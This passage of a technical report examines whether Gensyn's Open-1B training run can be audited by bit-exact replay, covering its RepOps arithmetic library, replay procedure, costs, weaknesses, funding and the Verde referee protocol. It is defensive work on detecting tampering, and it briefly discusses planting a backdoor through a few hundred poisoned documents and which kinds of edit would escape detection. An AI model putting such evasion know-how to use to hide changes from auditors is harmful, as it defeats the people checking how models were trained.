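| Segment in a late stage with a low learning rate | the same | high for edits well above r(k), low for smaller ones |
| Optimizer state | saved running averages at the end of the segment | high for large changes if the auditor compares the averages, low if they compare only weights |
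| Handover between stages | last file of one stage and first file of the next | almost certain if both are public |
| Average of several models | all the input models and their proportions | almost certain for any change beyond rounding |
| Format conversion | original file, program version, settings and any sample text | almost certain if the conversion is exactly repeatable, otherwise low for small edits |
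| After the last checkpoint | last checkpoint and main file | almost certain |
| Harmful text in the declared data | the dataset itself | none from replay, and otherwise dependent on inspecting the data and testing behavior |

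## Open-1B and bit-exact replay

If an honest replay differs slightly from the published weights, a small enough edit can pass as rounding error. Gensyn, a company that makes software for checking machine-learning computations, trained Open-1B so that an honest replay gives exactly the same bits, even on a different type of chip. The auditor can therefore set the tolerance for differences to zero.

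### The run and its records

Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, which has 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Four-fifths of the text came from two collections of web pages, and the rest from collections of code, mathematics and science. The run took 80,957 steps on 48 H100 GPUs, in six machines (nodes) of eight GPUs each. Gensyn released the complete dataset, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash of the training state at every step.

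For most of the run, 100 steps cover 472 million tokens, less than a quarter of one of Pythia's later segments. The checkpoints also contain what an auditor needs to resume training exactly. Open-1B keeps its weights in bfloat16 throughout training, so saving them in 16 bits loses no precision, and it saves both of the optimizer's averages in 32 bits. Each checkpoint therefore takes 10 bytes per weight, or about 16 GB, and all of the roughly 810 checkpoints take 13 TB.

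The hash covers each GPU's batches of text and its share of the weights, optimizer averages and gradients. A replay that matches the hash therefore rules out changes to the optimizer state as well as the weights.

Engineering problems interrupted the run, so Gensyn completed it in seven stretches. After each interruption, the team restarted from the latest checkpoint, repeated some steps and compared the new hashes with the old ones. This was a useful test of whether the cluster could reproduce its own work, but it is weaker evidence of reproducibility on other hardware.

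### The same bits from different chips

Gensyn's arithmetic library, RepOps, replaces the usual operations with versions that round in the same way on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. The main difficulty is the order of additions. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum:

C_ij = A_i1 · B_1j + A_i2 · B_2j + … + A_iK · B_Kj

The entries do not depend on one another, so a GPU can compute many of them at once. The simplest method in *Verde*, an earlier Gensyn paper, has the GPU add the terms within each entry one after another in a fixed order, which leaves some of its parallel hardware idle.

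Open-1B avoids part of this problem by doing most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit whole numbers. Whole numbers add up exactly as long as the total fits, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, and the longest sums in the model's feed-forward layers have 5,632 terms when it makes a prediction, so the total can't exceed about 92 million. That is far below the 32-bit limit of 2.1 billion. Rounding happens only when the program converts numbers to 8 bits or back.

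Chips also differ in how they calculate a × b + c. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the chip rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0001, but if it rounds the product first, it gets 1.02 − 1.02 = 0. RepOps rounds the product first on all hardware.

Apple GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while other chips normally keep them, so RepOps sets them to zero everywhere. Division can also give different results, because a CPU divides by 6 directly while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6. Donaghy and colleagues multiply by the rounded value on both.

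Random numbers usually depend on the chip as well, even with the same seed. RepOps calculates each one directly from the seed and its position in the sequence:

random number i = f(seed, i)

A GPU can then compute the 1,000th random number without computing the 999 before it, and the result doesn't depend on how the GPU divides the work. An auditor can therefore regenerate the starting weights from the seed, 42. Open-1B doesn't use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the remaining random choices concern the data order.

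### One stream of text for any number of GPUs

The training program builds a single stream of text before it divides the work among GPUs. One random-number generator chooses which of the four sources supplies the next document, another orders the files within each source, and a third orders the documents within each file. The program joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. The extra token is the prediction target for the last of the 4,096 input positions.

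The number of GPUs affects only which of them reads a given window. With R GPUs, numbered from zero, window m goes to GPU

m mod R

which is the remainder when m is divided by R. With 48 GPUs, window 30 goes to GPU 30, and with eight it goes to GPU 6. Its text is the same either way.

To start mid-run, the auditor also needs to know where the program was in the data stream. Each checkpoint includes the number of documents used from each source, the state of the generator that chooses between sources, and any text left over from the last window.

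The GPUs then have to add their gradients together. Standard communication software sets the order of these additions to suit the network. Donaghy and colleagues found that its sums matched those computed on a single device to within about one part in 100 billion, but not bit for bit, so they wrote their own communication routines with a fixed order. This extended RepOps, which in 2025 could reproduce only programs that ran on a single GPU.

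### Replaying one step on one device

An auditor with one device has to imitate all 48 GPUs in turn. For most of the run, each GPU processed six micro-batches per step, with four windows in each. The replay works as follows:

1. Load the weights, optimizer averages and data position from the checkpoint.
2. Compute the gradients for the first GPU's six micro-batches, one at a time, and average them in the original order.
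3. Repeat this for the other 47 GPUs. Average the gradients within each node of eight.
4. Average the six results, using the same pairs as the cluster did.
5. Apply the optimizer's update to the weights.
6. Hash the new state and compare it with the published hash.

If g₁ to g₈ are the gradients from one node's GPUs, the average for that node is

a = (((g₁ + g₂) + g₃) + … + g₈) · (1/8)

The six node averages then combine as

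G = [ ((a₁ + a₂) + (a₃ + a₄)) + (a₅ + a₆) ] · (1/6)

Moving the brackets would change the rounding, so the auditor needs to know that the run used six nodes of eight GPUs, even though that layout doesn't affect the text in each batch.

A full gradient in 32 bits takes about 6.4 GB, so storing all 48 would need more than 300 GB. The audit program keeps a running sum within each node and adds pairs of node averages as soon as both are ready. It moves partial sums to disk until they are needed.

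The replay also has to skip the same updates as the original run. The training program skipped five updates whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5, which happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. An exact replay computes the same gradients and so skips the same updates, while an approximate one could compute a norm on the other side of the limit and skip different ones.

### What exactness costs

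Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with standard PyTorch on the same architecture and data. The table shows tokens per second without hashing.

| Version | One node (8 GPUs) | Six nodes (48 GPUs) | Slowdown on one node | Slowdown on six nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch, bfloat16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 | — | — |
| RepOps, 8-bit (used for Open-1B) | 42,100 | 217,500 | 6.8 times | 5.2 times |
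| RepOps, bfloat16 | 23,600 | 129,100 | 12.2 times | 8.8 times |

The gap is smaller on six nodes partly because the cluster had a slow network, which slowed the faster PyTorch version more. Hashing takes another 6 seconds per step, about a fifth of the running time on six nodes. With hashing included, the 8-bit version processed 169,400 tokens per second, while standard PyTorch processed 6.7 times as many. At these speeds, PyTorch would have needed about four days for the whole run, which took Open-1B nearly 28.

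*Verde* had earlier reported a smaller slowdown. Training a Llama model with about a billion weights on an A100 took 67 percent longer with RepOps. But the runs with and without RepOps both used 32-bit numbers, which are much slower on these GPUs than the 16-bit format developers normally use. The Open-1B figures are a better guide to the slowdown a developer would see.

The hashing overhead should fall. Gensyn copied the training state to the main processor to hash it, but plans to hash it on the GPUs instead. A developer could also hash less often, though an auditor would then know less precisely where a failed replay went wrong.

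Open-1B is also a weaker model than OLMo 2 1B. Across ten benchmarks it averaged 25.4, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B at the end of pretraining. The gap was especially large on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where Open-1B scored 30.0 and OLMo 2 1B scored 50.1. Open-1B did better on two of the ten, including a set of hard science questions.

OLMo 2 1B had read 4 trillion tokens by then, ten times as many, and Donaghy and colleagues put Open-1B's lower scores down to this. But their own data suggest that the 8-bit arithmetic also mattered. They trained the same architecture in ordinary bfloat16 on the same text, and after 400 billion tokens its loss was about 0.2 nats lower. They also fitted a curve to Open-1B's loss on held-out text, where T is the number of tokens in billions:

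L(T) ≈ 3.44 · T^(−0.050)

By this curve, training on ten times as much text would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, lowering the final loss of 2.58 by about 0.28 nats. This is only a rough guide because it extends the curve well beyond the data, but it suggests that using 8-bit numbers raised the loss by most of the amount that ten times the text would have lowered it. A developer could avoid that increase with the bfloat16 version of RepOps, but training would take about 1.7 times as long again.

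### How long an audit would take

The reported speed on one node gives a rough estimate for a single H100. Eight GPUs processed 42,100 tokens per second without hashing, so one would process about 5,260. A typical step has 4,718,592 tokens:

4,718,592 / 5,260 ≈ 897 seconds, or 15 minutes

The batch was smaller at the start of the run and larger at the end, so the time per step varies.

| Part of the run | Tokens per step | One step | 100 steps |
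|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 billion tokens | 3.1 million | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| Next 356 billion | 4.7 million | 15 minutes | 25 hours |
| Last 40 billion | 9.4 million | 30 minutes | 50 hours |

These figures exclude hashing and assume that one GPU is as efficient alone as in a group of eight. It may be less efficient alone because it has to hold the whole training state. The harness also runs on consumer GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors, but most of these would be much slower.

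An auditor can check a step in 15 minutes only if it comes directly after a published checkpoint, as one step in a hundred does. To check the 57th step of a segment, they first have to compute the 56 before it, which takes about 14 hours. It makes more sense to treat the whole segment as the unit of work, especially as replaying it checks every step in it.

Replaying the whole run would take one H100 about 880 days, or 21,000 GPU-hours. With 810 GPUs, one for each segment, auditors could finish in just over two days. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $63,000, which a university or a public agency could afford.

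Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing the work among many volunteers, each of whom certifies some of the steps. Someone would have to track which steps are done and check that the reports are genuine. A false report of success is easy to write because the correct hash is already public. Several independent replays of each segment would help, as would signed reports from organizations with a reputation to lose.

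### Is the run fully auditable?

Donaghy and colleagues call Open-1B "fully auditable", meaning anyone can reproduce every operation on every piece of training data. For the steps an auditor replays, this is a major improvement on other open releases. Changing one document in a batch, or a single bit of one weight, would change the hash. An exact replay could therefore expose even the few hundred documents that may be enough to plant a backdoor, if the publisher had left them out of the declared data.

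The run can be audited, but its hash alone can't prove how the model was trained. The paper claims that the run produces a single hash, "which definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". The hash only fixes which final state Gensyn is vouching for, and the proof comes from replaying the steps that lead to it. An edit in a segment that nobody has replayed would go undetected.

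Nobody seems to have published a count of the steps that outsiders have replayed, so for now the public evidence consists mainly of Gensyn's own tests. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2026) gave its best poster award to work on bitwise-reproducible operators by researchers from Gensyn and New York University. The award is encouraging for the general method, but it doesn't show whether Open-1B passes a replay check.

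Exact replay also can't show that the declared data is safe. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that it does not remove biases, but argue that an auditor can use it to learn which ones may be present. This is too optimistic for 450 billion tokens of mostly web text. The team relied largely on filtering already done by the creators of the four source collections.

### The arithmetic library

Another weakness of the audit is that the auditor runs the publisher's own arithmetic library, RepOps. Donaghy and colleagues released the training and evaluation code but describe RepOps as proprietary, and it is unclear how much of its source code is public. Gensyn says in its documentation for REE, a related product for running finished models, that the scripts are open source but other components are proprietary and come from its servers under a license. The same may be true of RepOps.

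In an earlier training attempt, the gradients slowly grew from about step 25,000. Donaghy and colleagues traced the problem to their 8-bit attention code, which was returning a gradient of zero for one of the three main inputs to attention. Anyone who had replayed those steps with the same library would have got the same zeros and the same hashes, so the replay would have passed even though the training wasn't following the published recipe.

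This error was accidental, and the team found and fixed it. But an exact match shows only that the same software gives the same answer on two machines. An auditor also needs evidence that the software performs the declared calculation.

An auditor could get this evidence by running a few steps in ordinary PyTorch and comparing the gradients. This would reveal a large error, such as the missing attention gradient, but a small one might be mistaken for rounding error. The tolerance problem therefore returns in a milder form, but the auditor only has to test the library's operations, not thousands of training steps.

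Someone outside Gensyn could provide a stronger check by writing a second version of RepOps from a full description of its rounding rules. This version could be very slow, as long as it produced the same bits. If the two independently written programs agreed on a step, a hidden change in one of them would be very unlikely. Microsoft's RepDL, an open-source library that also fixes the order of operations, shows that outsiders can build such tools. Its results would not automatically match those of RepOps, because the two libraries may fix different orders.

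Auditors of Open-1B will also need the version of RepOps that the training run used, or one that gives identical results, for as long as anyone wants to check the model. In REE, for example, one update changed the exact output of a common normalization step. Gensyn warns that some older results may no longer pass its check, and users have to verify those with the older version.

### Who funds the work

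All nine people credited with Open-1B work for Gensyn. According to *Gensyn's Vision* (2026), a profile by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the company has raised more than $80 million from investors including the venture-capital firm a16z. In December 2025, Gensyn announced the sale of a cryptocurrency token, which it launched in April 2026. In the announcement, it said the token would be used for payment and governance on its computing network, and it promoted verification as one of the network's selling points.

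Gensyn therefore has a financial interest in persuading people that approximate checks are inadequate. This is a reason to read its criticism of other open models with some care, but it doesn't make an exact replay any less convincing, because anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the bits match.

A more practical concern is whether Gensyn will keep supporting audits. In November 2026, its home page, *machines that predict the future*, mostly featured work on prediction markets. The company has already stopped maintaining several products from its test network. If it also stopped distributing RepOps, and nobody else had the code, auditors could no longer replay Open-1B exactly. They could only make an approximate comparison, though the checkpoints and data would still be unusually complete.

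### Settling disputes with a referee

Gensyn developed RepOps for a different problem, checking training done on rented computers. In its summary of *Verde*, the company describes a market in which anyone can rent out computing power, from a data center to a MacBook. A customer who trains a model this way can't easily tell whether the supplier did the work correctly. Under Verde, the customer gives the same job to at least two suppliers. If their results differ, a referee with much less computing power decides which one is wrong.

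The referee uses the suppliers' checkpoint hashes to find the step where their training runs first differ. Both suppliers then repeat that step and list every operation in it, such as a matrix multiplication, with hashes of the inputs and outputs. The referee goes to the first operation where the lists differ.

Suppose both lists match through operation 41. For operation 42, both suppliers report that they multiplied 2 by 3, but one got 6 and the other got 7. The referee does the multiplication and rejects the supplier that got 7. If the suppliers had disagreed about which operation to perform, the referee would have checked the customer's description of the model. If they had disagreed about the inputs, it would have traced them back to an earlier operation or to the checkpoint at the start of the step.

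To make the tracing efficient, Verde arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, combining pairs of hashes into new ones until only one is left. A supplier can then prove that an input belongs to a checkpoint by sending a few hashes from the tree, about 20 for a checkpoint with a million entries. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

At least two suppliers have to do the whole job, so the customer pays for at least twice the computation, plus the overhead of RepOps. This is still far less computation than a cryptographic proof needs, though such a proof lets a supplier show that it ran a program correctly without anyone repeating the work. *Verde* estimates that these proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original job. For a network with 125 million weights, proving a single training step took about 15 minutes.

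Verde guarantees the right result if at least one supplier is honest. If they all return the same wrong result, the customer accepts it because there is no dispute. If they are all dishonest but disagree, the referee can reject all but one, and the customer still gets a wrong result.

The same method could settle a dispute between a publisher and an auditor. If the auditor reported that a replay had failed and the publisher said the auditor had made a mistake, a referee could decide who was right without trusting either side. A referee would be less useful for Open-1B, because the published hashes already show the auditor which step went wrong, and anyone else with a suitable GPU can repeat the segment in a day or two. It would be more useful for a model so large that few outsiders could replay even one step, but somebody besides the publisher would still have to run the disputed part of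 the training.
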